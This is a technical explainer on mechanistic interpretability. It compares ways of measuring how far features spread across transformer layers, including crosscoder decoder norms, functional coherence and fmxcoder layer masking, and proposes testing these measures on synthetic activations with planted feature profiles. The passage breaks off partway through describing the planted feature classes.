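# Testing measures of cross-layer feature spread on toy models with planted features

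## What does it mean for a feature to be spread across layers, and why plant features to test it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal activations and weights. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they receive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result for layer $\ell$ as

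$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have written so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 adds is still present at layer 10, unless some layer in between subtracts it.

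A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, could not settle on a satisfactory definition, but they used a simple picture in which each feature has a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have the values $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector contains $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later conceded that this picture mixes up the claim that every feature has a single dimension with the claim that features add and scale as vectors do. He considers the second claim the important one.

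A network may have many more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra features along overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them. Storing features this way is called superposition. It remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, though a widely used one.

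Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret because one neuron takes part in many features. The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary, most commonly a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of numbers, $z = \sigma(Uh + b)$, where $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = Dz + c$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active entries. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the entries of $z$ latents and keep the word "feature" for what the network itself represents. Researchers have to show that a recovery method's latents match these features.

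### The crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder covers one layer. If a feature stays in the residual stream for ten layers, ten autoencoders will each learn a copy of it, and nothing in the method links the copies. The preliminary note *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024) proposed a single dictionary for all layers.

One of the two cases they had in mind is persistence. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present from layer $L$ onwards, the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Per-layer dictionaries would list 13 features (five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three of feature 3), while an ideal crosscoder would list three.

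The other case is joint computation. Each layer only adds to the stream, so two neighbouring layers receive nearly the same input and write to the same sum. They are almost parallel branches, except that the earlier layer also feeds into the later one. A calculation that needs only one step could therefore be split between them. Lindsey and colleagues think this is quite natural when a model has more layers than the calculation has steps. When many features share neurons in this way, they are in cross-layer superposition.

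The encoder of a crosscoder sums contributions from every layer's activations $a^\ell(x)$ on an input $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{enc}\,a^{\ell}(x) + b_{enc}\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds each layer from the same list of latent activations, with its own weights for each layer:

$$\hat a^{\ell}(x) = W^{\ell}_{dec}\,f(x) + b^{\ell}_{dec}.$$

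Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity, here with the coefficient $\lambda$ that Barez and colleagues write out:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\big\|a^{\ell}(x)-\hat a^{\ell}(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_{\ell}\big\|W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\big\|.$$

Each latent $i$ thus has one activation $f_i(x)$ for the whole network and a separate decoder vector $W^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ for every layer. The length of that vector is the latent's decoder norm at layer $\ell$, and researchers use these norms to judge which layers the feature is present in. The penalty on a latent scales with the sum of its decoder norms. Lindsey and colleagues also discuss a version that uses the length of the concatenated decoder vectors instead, which suits cases where finding layer-specific features does not matter.

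In earlier work, Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers and treated a feature as the same if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder latent can have a different direction at each layer, but its activation is shared across layers, so features at different layers count as the same if they fire on the same inputs. A single latent can therefore represent a feature whose direction changes between layers, but it can also combine features that have nothing in common except that they fire together.

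### Four situations that can look alike

Suppose a crosscoder latent has large decoder norms at several layers. At least four different states of affairs could lie behind it.

A feature may be present in many layers because a single layer wrote it to the residual stream and it stayed there. This is a copied feature. If several layers each computed part of it, it is a jointly computed feature.

The network may also have reached a result in steps, through intermediate features. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), for example, an 18-layer model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". Features for the words promoted features for saying each word's first letter, and these promoted a feature for saying "DAG". The computation spans several layers even though no single feature in the chain has to.

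Finally, what looks like one feature may be several distinct local features that happen to fire together. Olah asks a related question in the Anthropic update about what separates one feature with several dimensions from several one-dimensional features that co-occur. He suggests that continuity may be a sign of a single feature, for instance if the representation of midnight on Tuesday lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, but he is not confident in any of his definitions.

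A calculation with invented numbers for a four-layer network shows how close these cases can be. We assume that the features in question always fire together at strength 1, that different features have perpendicular directions, and that one crosscoder latent perfectly reconstructs the stream after each layer.

| Situation | What the MLPs of layers 1 to 4 write | Decoder norms of one latent in the residual stream |
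|---|---|---|
| Copied feature | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Jointly computed feature | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Feature made in layer 2, amplified in layer 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Two steps: feature A, then feature B made from A | A: 0, 1, 0, 0; B: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1.41, 1.41 |
| Two local computations: layer 3 erases P and writes Q | P: 0, 1, −1, 0; Q: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

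The copied feature and the pair P and Q have identical norms. The two-step computation builds up over layers 2 and 3, much like the jointly computed feature. Looking at directions would help in the constructed case, because the latent's direction turns 90 degrees between P and Q. It would help less in real models, where single features also seem to change direction from layer to layer.

Amplification matches joint computation in both columns, and no list of norms can distinguish them because norms don't show what layer 3 reads. In joint computation, layer 3 computes its half from the original inputs, so deleting layer 2's contribution leaves 0.5 in the stream. In amplification, layer 3 reads only what layer 2 wrote, so deleting that contribution leaves nothing.

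A feature can be spread across layers in its representation or in its computation. Its representation is spread if the feature is present in the activations of several layers, and its computation is spread if several layers help produce it. A copied feature is spread only in representation, while a jointly computed feature is spread in both ways. The literature does not always separate the two. For example, *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) defines global features as those that several layers build jointly or that persist across many layers, so the term covers both kinds of spread.

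The results also depend on where a dictionary takes its data. In the residual stream, persistence alone produces norms at many layers, whereas a dictionary of MLP outputs would show a copied feature only at the layer that wrote it. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues moves partway toward this, with latents that read the stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. But using MLP outputs does not separate joint computation from amplification, as the middle column of the table shows. Transcoders can also misrepresent multi-step computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* documents transcoders that rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit.

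### What the first crosscoder found in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model, and 18 separate sparse autoencoders for comparison. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a clearly lower loss, although at large training budgets it needed about twice the compute to match the autoencoders. They concluded that the layers contain much redundant structure. That seems right, but copying from one layer to the next would be enough to produce this redundancy.

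They then plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents, with each latent's largest norm set to 1. Most latents peaked at a particular layer and decayed on either side. The decay was sometimes sudden, which suggests a localised feature. More often it was gradual, and many latents kept substantial norm across most or even all layers. This is consistent with an experiment on restricted crosscoders, in which each latent could cover only a window of neighbouring layers. The loss fell roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no particular width captured most of the benefit.

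The gradual decays are harder to interpret because Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations separately before training, so that all layers would count about equally in the loss. If the overall size of the residual stream doubles between two layers, this rescaling halves the norm of an unchanged feature. A falling norm can therefore mean that the network is removing a feature or only that the rest of the residual stream has grown, and the published norms alone can't be used to tell which.

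Lindsey and colleagues found that feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Some latents persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. If the residual stream only carried a feature along, its direction would stay fixed, because adding other vectors to the stream does not rotate the feature's own vector. They therefore inferred that the residual connections were not just relaying the features.

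A second crosscoder, trained on the stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output, gave a possible reason. For latents with a sizeable norm on both sides, the two directions were only weakly aligned on average, and the alignment varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features with their content unchanged but in a different direction. This is plausible, but a latent that covers two different features in neighbouring layers would also appear to drift, and the norms and directions alone cannot rule that out.

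Lindsey and colleagues call the gradual profiles consistent with cross-layer superposition, but add that a feature could instead be "unambiguously produced at one layer and then amplified at the next". Telling the two explanations apart would take more research, ideally an analysis of the circuit. Nearly two years later, Shi and colleagues still report the finding with the same reservation.

### Why the true layers have to be known in advance

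Circuit analysis in a real model helps less than it might seem to. To test whether layer 3 amplifies what layer 2 wrote, a researcher must remove only the feature's contribution at layer 2, which requires knowing the feature's direction. That direction normally comes from a dictionary, whose reliability is in question. A close fit to the model's activations doesn't settle the question either. Ameisen and colleagues corrected their substitute model until its activations matched the original's exactly on a given prompt, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms. They therefore check their circuits by perturbing features, and find the results generally consistent with the circuits, with some deviations.

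The underlying problem is identifiability. Suppose the activations come from a true dictionary $D^*$ and true feature values $z^*$, so that $h = D^*z^*$ plus noise. Training identifies the features only if it recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$, up to reordering and rescaling. When feature directions overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same activations, and Barez and colleagues consider strong overlap probably unavoidable in large language models. A learned dictionary may then reconstruct the activations well but still have the wrong latents, with layer profiles that don't correspond to anything in the network.

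Measures of spread conflict in practice. Demou and colleagues found crosscoder latents in four language models whose decoder norms spread over nearly all layers, but whose activations depended on only about two. We don't know a feature's true layers in a language model, so we can't check either measure against them.

The designer of a planted feature knows which layers contain it. They choose its direction and strength at each layer, or build a network that computes it in known places, and then apply the measure as if the answer were unknown. Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that they used synthetic data for the same reason, because they had no ground truth for features in real networks.

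A single-layer experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, shows how much planted features can reveal. The experimenters placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally frequent, two common designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close counterpart in the dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.8). A different design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. Without the planted directions, the first two designs' reconstruction would have looked respectable, and a reader couldn't have known that they had missed nearly all the features.

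The obvious weakness of planted features is that they are artificial. Shi and colleagues point out that success shows only that a method can recover features from the chosen generator, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what their own toy results implied for real networks. Passing a test on planted features is therefore only a minimum requirement for a measure. If a measure fails when features are clean directions with known strengths, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, where conditions are probably harder.

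A test should check for both false spread, where a measure reports several layers for a feature planted in one, and false locality, where it reports one layer for a feature planted in several. Before counting either error, the test has to specify whether spread refers to where a feature is represented or where it is computed. For example, if layer 2 writes a feature and the residual stream carries it to layer 4, the feature is represented in three layers but computed in one. A report of "three layers" is then correct for representation but counts as false spread for computation.

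The three kinds of measure in common use are crosscoders, decoder norms and feature matching, which pairs latents from separate per-layer dictionaries by similarity. No published study seems to have planted features with known layer profiles and scored all three measures on them. Existing experiments each cover part of the problem, some with synthetic activations and some with small trained networks.

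## How is spread measured, and can the measures disagree about the same feature?

Researchers usually summarise a crosscoder latent's decoder norms in a single number. The oldest such number, the relative decoder norm, covers only two sources, which can be two layers or two models. It goes back to Lindsey and colleagues, but later papers write it in two different ways. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the latent's decoder vectors for the two sources, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, take the second source's share of the total:

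$$r = \frac{\|d_2\|}{\|d_1\|+\|d_2\|}.$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger one:

$$\Delta = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_2\|-\|d_1\|}{\max(\|d_1\|,\|d_2\|)}\right).$$

$\Delta$ and $r$ are both 0 for a latent that writes only to source 1, 0.5 for equal norms and 1 for a latent that writes only to source 2. In between they differ, which can change a latent's label. Minder and colleagues compared a model before and after chat training and called a latent exclusive to the chat model if $\Delta$ was at least 0.9, which means the smaller norm is at most a fifth of the larger. The same cut-off on $r$ requires at most a ninth. A latent with norms 0.15 and 1 has a $\Delta$ of 0.925 and an $r$ of 0.87, so it counts as exclusive only under $\Delta$.

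### From two sources to many layers

For more than two layers, Demou and colleagues use norm coherence. If $N_\ell$ is the latent's decoder norm at layer $\ell$, then

$$c^{n} = \frac{\sum_\ell N_\ell}{\max_\ell N_\ell}.$$

This is 1 if the latent writes to one layer and $L$ if it writes equally to all $L$ layers. Two other formulas have the same range. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_\ell N_\ell\right)^2}{\sum_\ell N_\ell^2},$$

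and the exponential of the entropy is

$$e^{H} = \exp\Big(-\sum_\ell p_\ell \ln p_\ell\Big), \qquad p_\ell = \frac{N_\ell}{\sum_k N_k}.$$

Interpretability researchers already use both measures for related purposes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies the participation ratio to the variances of residual-stream activations and interprets the result as a number of equally active dimensions. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses the exponential of the entropy to estimate how many latents in the next layer a given latent connects to.

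For a latent with decoder norms of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in four layers, norm coherence is 1.75, the participation ratio is 2.33, the exponential of the entropy is 2.60, and a plain count of layers with a non-zero norm is 3. Norm coherence is the sum of the norms divided by the largest. The participation ratio is the number of layers that would give the same concentration if they shared the norms equally, with concentration measured by squares. The exponential of the entropy makes the same comparison using entropy, which gives weak layers more weight.

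The four numbers belong to one family, which ecologists use to say how many equally common species would be as diverse as a given community:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_\ell p_\ell^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The plain count is $D_0$, the exponential of the entropy is the limit of $D_q$ as $q \to 1$, the participation ratio is $D_2$, and norm coherence is the limit as $q \to \infty$. $D_q$ never rises as $q$ rises, so a latent's norm coherence is never larger than its other three measures. The measures can still rank two latents in opposite orders, as these invented profiles show.

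| Decoder norms | Norm coherence | Participation ratio | Exponential of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| 1, 1, then six zeros | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1, then seven norms of 0.12 | 1.84 | 3.08 | 4.84 |

The last latent has one strong layer and a weak trace in seven others. It is less spread than the two-layer latent by norm coherence but more than twice as spread by entropy. If the weak traces come from noise in training, norm coherence is the safer choice, though it still adds up all seven. Some researchers would square the norms first, because squared norms correspond to variance. Squaring lowers the three values for the first latent to 1.31, 1.62 and 1.95. A statement such as "this feature covers two and a half layers" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used.

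None of these numbers depends on the order of the layers. A latent with norms 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25 scores the same as the first one in the table, although its profile has a gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) defines a measure that does depend on order, the cross-layer decoder ratio. For cross-layer transcoders, this is the fraction of a latent's decoder norm that goes to layers after the one it reads. In transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, most latents scored above 0.8. In late layers, a separate group whose encoders matched single MLP neurons scored around 0.5. The ratio is hard to compare between depths, since a latent that writes equally to every available layer scores close to 1 if fifteen layers follow and much less if only one does. Comparing the two groups at the same depth avoids this problem.

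Decoder norms also depend on the training penalty. Minder and colleagues show that an L1 penalty can push a feature's decoder norm to zero at a source where the feature is present, which makes the feature look more local than it is (false locality).

### Functional coherence

Decoder norms describe where a latent writes. Demou and colleagues wanted to know which layers its activation depends on. For each layer they replace that layer's input to the crosscoder with zeros, leave the other inputs alone, and record how much the latent's activation $z$ changes. With $M_\ell(x)$ for the input after zeroing layer $\ell$, the average relative change is

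$$S_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z(x)-z(M_\ell(x))}{z(x)+\epsilon}\right|\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number ($10^{-8}$) that prevents division by zero. Functional coherence is then the same ratio as before, with $S_\ell$ in place of the decoder norm:

$$c^{f} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

The average only makes sense over inputs where the latent is active. If a latent is inactive on an input and zeroing a layer raises its activation to 0.1, that input alone contributes a relative change of ten million.

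A latent's decoder norms do not determine its functional coherence, because the encoder has separate weights. The latent with decoder norms 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 could read from one layer or from all four. It could even read only from layer 4, where its decoder norm is 0.

Functional coherence can also produce false spread. Suppose a feature exists only in layer 1, where it adds 1 to the latent's input. Layers 2 to 4 each add 1 on every token, and the latent's bias of −3 cancels these constants. The latent detects the feature perfectly. But zeroing any one layer brings its activation to 0, so functional coherence is 4, even though layers 2 to 4 contain no information about the feature. Replacing a layer with its average activation instead of zeros would remove this error, as would centring the activations before training.

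The second case involves a threshold. Suppose the four layers contribute 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to a latent that is set to zero whenever its total is below 0.95. Removing any one layer brings the latent to zero, so functional coherence is again 4. Without the threshold, it would be 1.43. The threshold has this effect only on inputs that put the latent's total near 0.95, and the frequency of such inputs will vary between latents.

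Bayazit and colleagues propose a measure based on a latent's effect on the model's output. They trained crosscoders on the same layer at several stages of a model's training. For each stage, they estimated how much deleting a latent would weaken the model's preference for the grammatical word over an ungrammatical one, then calculated that stage's share of the total. In Pythia-1B, a latent for singular "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. The same calculation could be done across layers instead of training stages, but deleting a feature from the residual stream at one layer also removes it from later layers, so the effects would overlap.

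### The gap between writing and reading

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT2-Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and covered the residual stream after eight consecutive middle layers, such as layers 8 to 15 of the 24 in Pythia-410M. They enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latent activations in a batch of tokens, here 64 per token on average. For most models, they trained on 500 million tokens.

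On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 out of a possible 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2.

Demou and colleagues treat the even norms as established by earlier work. The plot from Lindsey and colleagues only loosely supports this, because most latents in it peaked at one layer and decayed on either side. Still, the two results conflict less than they seem to. A latent that peaks in the fourth of eight layers and loses 5% of its norm per layer in each direction has a norm coherence of 7.2. Eight neighbouring layers are also only a third of a 24-layer model. The training differed too. Lindsey and colleagues penalised the sum of decoder norms, while BatchTopK, as Minder and colleagues point out, puts no direct penalty on them.

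Demou and colleagues interpret the low functional coherence as a failure to learn cross-layer features, and they name two causes. First, a crosscoder's weights at different layers are independent parameters, and its reconstruction error is a sum of one term per layer, so nothing in training forces a latent to represent the same feature at layer 8 and layer 15. Second, training does not penalize relying on a single layer.

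Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both. Each encoder weight belongs to one activation dimension $j$, one latent $i$ and one layer $\ell$. An fmxcoder computes it from three small matrices:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form with its own matrices. All latents share the layer matrices $C_\ell$, which for Pythia-410M contain only 1,512 numbers in total. An update to one layer's matrix therefore changes every latent's weights at that layer. Demou and colleagues chose the matrix sizes so that the fmxcoder has about as many parameters as a standard crosscoder.

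They address the second cause with layer masking. During training, they set each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, separately for every token, but still require the crosscoder to reconstruct all the layers. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked. The main experiments use $p=0.05$ or no masking.

The results for Pythia-410M show what each change contributed. The probing score is the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of the single latent that best identifies a class, such as a language or a profession, averaged over six tasks.

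| Dictionary | Mean squared rebuilding error | Probing score | Functional coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder per layer | 0.03 | 65.0 | – |
| Standard crosscoder | 0.05 | 47.4 | about 2 |
| fmxcoder without masking | 0.03 | 74.3 | about 2 |
| fmxcoder with 5% masking | 0.03 | 68.1 | roughly doubled |

The factorization alone repaired the rebuilding error and the probing score but did not change functional coherence. Masking a standard crosscoder did not raise functional coherence either, but combining masking with the factorization did. In further runs on Pythia-410M, Demou and colleagues cut the number of parameters to an eighth. Without masking, functional coherence stayed between 1.5 and 2.1, so dictionary size does not seem to control it. Raising $p$ to 0.1 increased functional coherence to about 4, but the probing score fell by up to 14 points.

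The best probing scores thus came from dictionaries whose latents depended on about two layers. The same pattern holds on the other three models, where masking lowered the fmxcoder's score by 5 to 9 points. This suggests that standard crosscoders do poorly more because of their independent weights than because of low functional coherence.

Better evidence for functional coherence comes from the latents themselves. In an fmxcoder for Gemma2-2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9 and a digit detector had 1.0, though their norm coherences were similar (6.7 and 5.8). GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, labelled 1,195 to 3,319 latents per model as semantic in masked fmxcoders, compared with 128 to 405 in standard crosscoders. But this comparison leaves out the fmxcoder without masking, so the gain could come entirely from the factorization. Demou and colleagues also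 warn that the judge is not always reliable at telling semantic latents from others.

All the main results come from one training run per model and variant, so we don't know how much the averages would change with another random seed, or whether a latent that depends on layer 10 in one run would depend on layer 12 in another.

### What a planted copy would score

Functional coherence can be checked by calculation on a feature whose true profile is known. Plant a feature with strength $s$ in four layers, with the same strength in each and no noise. One encoder reads only layer 1 and sets $z=s$. Another takes a quarter of its input from each layer:

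$$z=\tfrac14 s+\tfrac14 s+\tfrac14 s+\tfrac14 s=s.$$

The two latents have the same activation on every input. With the same decoder, they reconstruct all four layers perfectly and incur the same sparsity penalty, so the training objective favours neither. Yet functional coherence is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, while norm coherence is 4 for both. If the measure is meant to show where the feature is represented, the first latent's score of 1 is false locality.

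Real activations are noisy, because an encoder also picks up interference from other features. Suppose the noise is independent between layers, with variance 1 in the first layer and variance 4 in each of the other three. The best linear estimate of $s$ weights each layer by one over its noise variance, so the weights are in the ratio $1 : 0.25 : 0.25 : 0.25$. If we count only the feature's own contribution to the latent, functional coherence is 1.75, even though the feature is equally strong in all four layers.

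Independent noise is a favourable assumption for a residual stream, which carries interference forward together with the feature. Suppose layer 2 contains everything in layer 1 plus some new interference, layer 3 adds more, and so on. The later layers then add no information about $s$ beyond what is in layer 1, so the best linear encoder reads layer 1 alone and functional coherence is exactly 1. In a real network, MLPs may amplify a feature or clean up interference, which would give the later layers some weight. But a well-trained encoder should produce a low score for a feature that is simply copied forward.

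A copied feature should therefore have high norm coherence and low functional coherence, which is the pattern Demou and colleagues found. Their measurements do not show that the feature is missing from the other layers. The large norms suggest that something related to the latent is present at those layers, because if nothing there varied with the latent, a decoder vector would only add error and training should shrink it. However, what is present may be a different feature that fires on the same inputs.

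This problem also arises in regression. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) discusses a popular measure of a variable's importance, which is how much worse the prediction becomes without it. The measure is near zero when the variable is highly correlated with the others, even if the variable matters. *Feature Importance* (2023) goes further and treats the importance of a perfectly correlated variable as impossible to estimate. The regression measure involves refitting the model after dropping a variable, whereas functional coherence keeps the encoder fixed. On the noise-free copy, refitting would give every layer an importance of zero, while zeroing gives full importance to whichever layer the encoder reads, so neither shows that the feature is in all four layers.

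There is experimental evidence that crosscoders face this ambiguity, but it comes from comparing models rather than layers. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on a small language model before and after further training, together with its teacher model. The two versions' activations differed by only 7 to 12% of their size. The crosscoder learned the sum of the two encoders, but their difference stayed close to its random starting value. When the researchers left one version's input empty, the latents that fired overlapped only weakly (0.27 to 0.34, where 1 is identical) with those from their more reliable method, which feeds the same activation into both inputs.

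Functional coherence also relies on emptying an input. Layers of a network probably differ more than these two models did, so training should constrain the encoder more. But some of a latent's apparent preference for a layer may still come from initialisation. Repeating the run with different random seeds would reveal this, because the preferred layer would change.

Decoder norms are more stable in this situation, since each decoder must rebuild its own source. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on two identical copies of one layer's activations. With TopK sparsity, or a penalty on the joined decoder vectors, the norms correctly showed no latent as exclusive to either copy. However, the test used only two sources and had no local features that could complicate the result.

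### Whether masking creates false spread

Layer masking breaks the tie for the noise-free copied feature in favour of a functional coherence of 4. When each layer is masked with probability $p=0.05$, the best encoder that reads one layer loses 5% of the feature's mean square, because it has nothing to read when that layer is masked. The best encoder that reads all four layers equally loses only 1.3%.

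This fits the fmxcoder results. Masking roughly doubled functional coherence on Pythia-410M and barely affected the reconstruction error, which would be hard to achieve if the other layers had contained no usable information. The doubling is weaker evidence that the dictionary found new cross-layer features, because masking trains latents to withstand the removal of a layer, which is what functional coherence measures. The score is therefore almost guaranteed to rise whenever the layers are redundant.

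Some of the evidence still supports Demou and colleagues. The digit detector with a functional coherence of 1.0 came from a masked fmxcoder. If digits were cleanly copied through all eight layers, spreading the encoder would have lowered the loss, but training left it on one layer. By the same calculation, masking should also spread the latents of a standard crosscoder, which it did not. Demou and colleagues say this is because independent weights give a latent no route to layers it does not already use. That can't be the whole reason, because a masked objective rewards weight on any layer that carries the feature. But the reward is small, under 4% of the feature's mean square in the four-layer example, and training may not find it. Alternatively, many of these latents may follow something that really is confined to one or two layers.

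Masking could train the encoder to read layers that don't contain a local feature, but only if the activity in those layers is related to the feature. If it is unrelated, those layers carry no information about the feature when its own layer is masked. Any weight on them then adds noise, so the best encoder still reads one layer.

The outcome changes if another feature in the other layers tends to fire at the same time. Suppose feature $A$ is planted only in layer 1 and feature $B$ only in layers 2 to 4. They are equally frequent, equally strong and free of noise, and each fires on 80% of the inputs where the other does. Without masking, the best linear encoder for $A$ uses only layer 1. With 5% masking, it also gives some weight to $B$, which can substitute for $A$ when layer 1 is missing. Functional coherence for $A$ then rises to about 1.1, or to about 1.4 with an overlap of 95%. These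 values leave out thresholds and biases, but they suggest that masking at this rate produces serious false spread only for features that are nearly inseparable. But real features have many partial substitutes, and their effects could add up.

Masking might also cause a dictionary to drop local features, since latents for local features take the full 5% loss and latents for copied features don't. The published counts are mixed. Masked fmxcoders had more latents for surface patterns than standard crosscoders on three of the four models, but fewer on Gemma2-2B (4,153 compared with 6,624).

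Demou and colleagues did not test any of this on planted features. All their experiments, including those in the appendices, use real language models. A direct test would train masked and unmasked crosscoders on synthetic activations that contain both copied and local features, and vary how often the local ones fire together with features in other layers. It should also measure how well a new linear readout can predict each latent's activation from each layer separately. On the noise-free copy, that readout would succeed at all four layers, whichever layer the encoder used.

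## How are features with a known layer profile planted in synthetic activations?

A designer plants features by drawing random feature values, multiplying each by a chosen direction and adding up the results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives the most developed recipe, but it produces activations for a single layer, so the multi-layer version described below is a proposed extension.

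The generator first selects which features fire on an input. Each feature $i$ has its own firing probability $p_i$. The generator draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature, and the feature fires ($z_i=1$) if $g_i$ falls in the top fraction $p_i$ of the normal distribution. Correlating the $g_i$ makes features fire together more often without changing how often each one fires.

The second step gives every firing feature a value,

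$$c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\eta_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's typical value, $\sigma_i$ sets how much it varies, and $\eta_i$ is another normally distributed number.

In the single-layer recipe, each feature has one direction $d_i$ of length 1, and the activation vector is the sum of all $c_id_i$ plus a constant. With several layers, a feature needs a direction $d_i^\ell$ and a strength $s_i^\ell$ at every layer $\ell$:

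$$a^\ell = \sum_i c_i\,s_i^\ell\,d_i^\ell + b^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell.$$

Here $b^\ell$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon^\ell$ is noise. Feature $i$ has the same value $c_i$ at every layer, which makes it one feature instead of several. The strengths $s_i^1,\dots,s_i^L$ are its layer profile, and a good measure of spread should return them.

A test should include both noise that is independent between layers and noise that accumulates along the residual stream, because the type of noise can determine the result. In the calculations for a copied feature, independent noise favoured an encoder that reads all the layers. Accumulating noise, $\varepsilon^\ell = \varepsilon^{\ell-1} + \nu^\ell$ with fresh noise $\nu^\ell$ at each layer, favoured one that reads only the first layer.

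Constants in the activations can make functional coherence indicate false spread. Real activations often have a few coordinates with large constant values. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plants 100 features in 50 dimensions and imitates these constants by adding a fixed vector with a single non-zero entry. In a test with several layers, the designer could add such a vector to only some of them.

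Most generators use random feature directions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) takes them from a sparse autoencoder trained on a small language model, Gemma-3-270M, and keeps a subset whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.2. A designer could do the same with a trained crosscoder's decoder vectors, so that each feature's direction changes realistically between layers, but any errors in those vectors would carry over to the planted features.

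### Five kinds of planted feature

The following four-layer profiles cover the main cases a measure has to distinguish. True spread is the norm coherence of the planted strengths, which is their sum divided by the largest strength.

| Planted class | Strengths at layers 1 to 4 | Direction | True spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0, 1, 0, 0 | – | 1 |
| Copied, fixed direction | 1, 1, 1, 1 | The same at every layer | 4 |
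| Copied, rotating direction | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Turns by 30 degrees per layer | 4 |
| Gradually strengthened | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | The same at every layer | 2.5 |
| Pair of local features that fire together | A: 1, 0, 0, 0; B: 0, 0, 1, 0 | Perpendicular | 1 each |

Local features test whether a measure reports spread that isn't there. In a residual stream, the profile 0, 1, 0, 0 means that layer 3 erases what layer 2 wrote, which may be uncommon in real networks. But the same profile arises naturally in MLP outputs.

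The two copied classes test for false locality. For the rotating class, the designer picks two perpendicular directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ and sets

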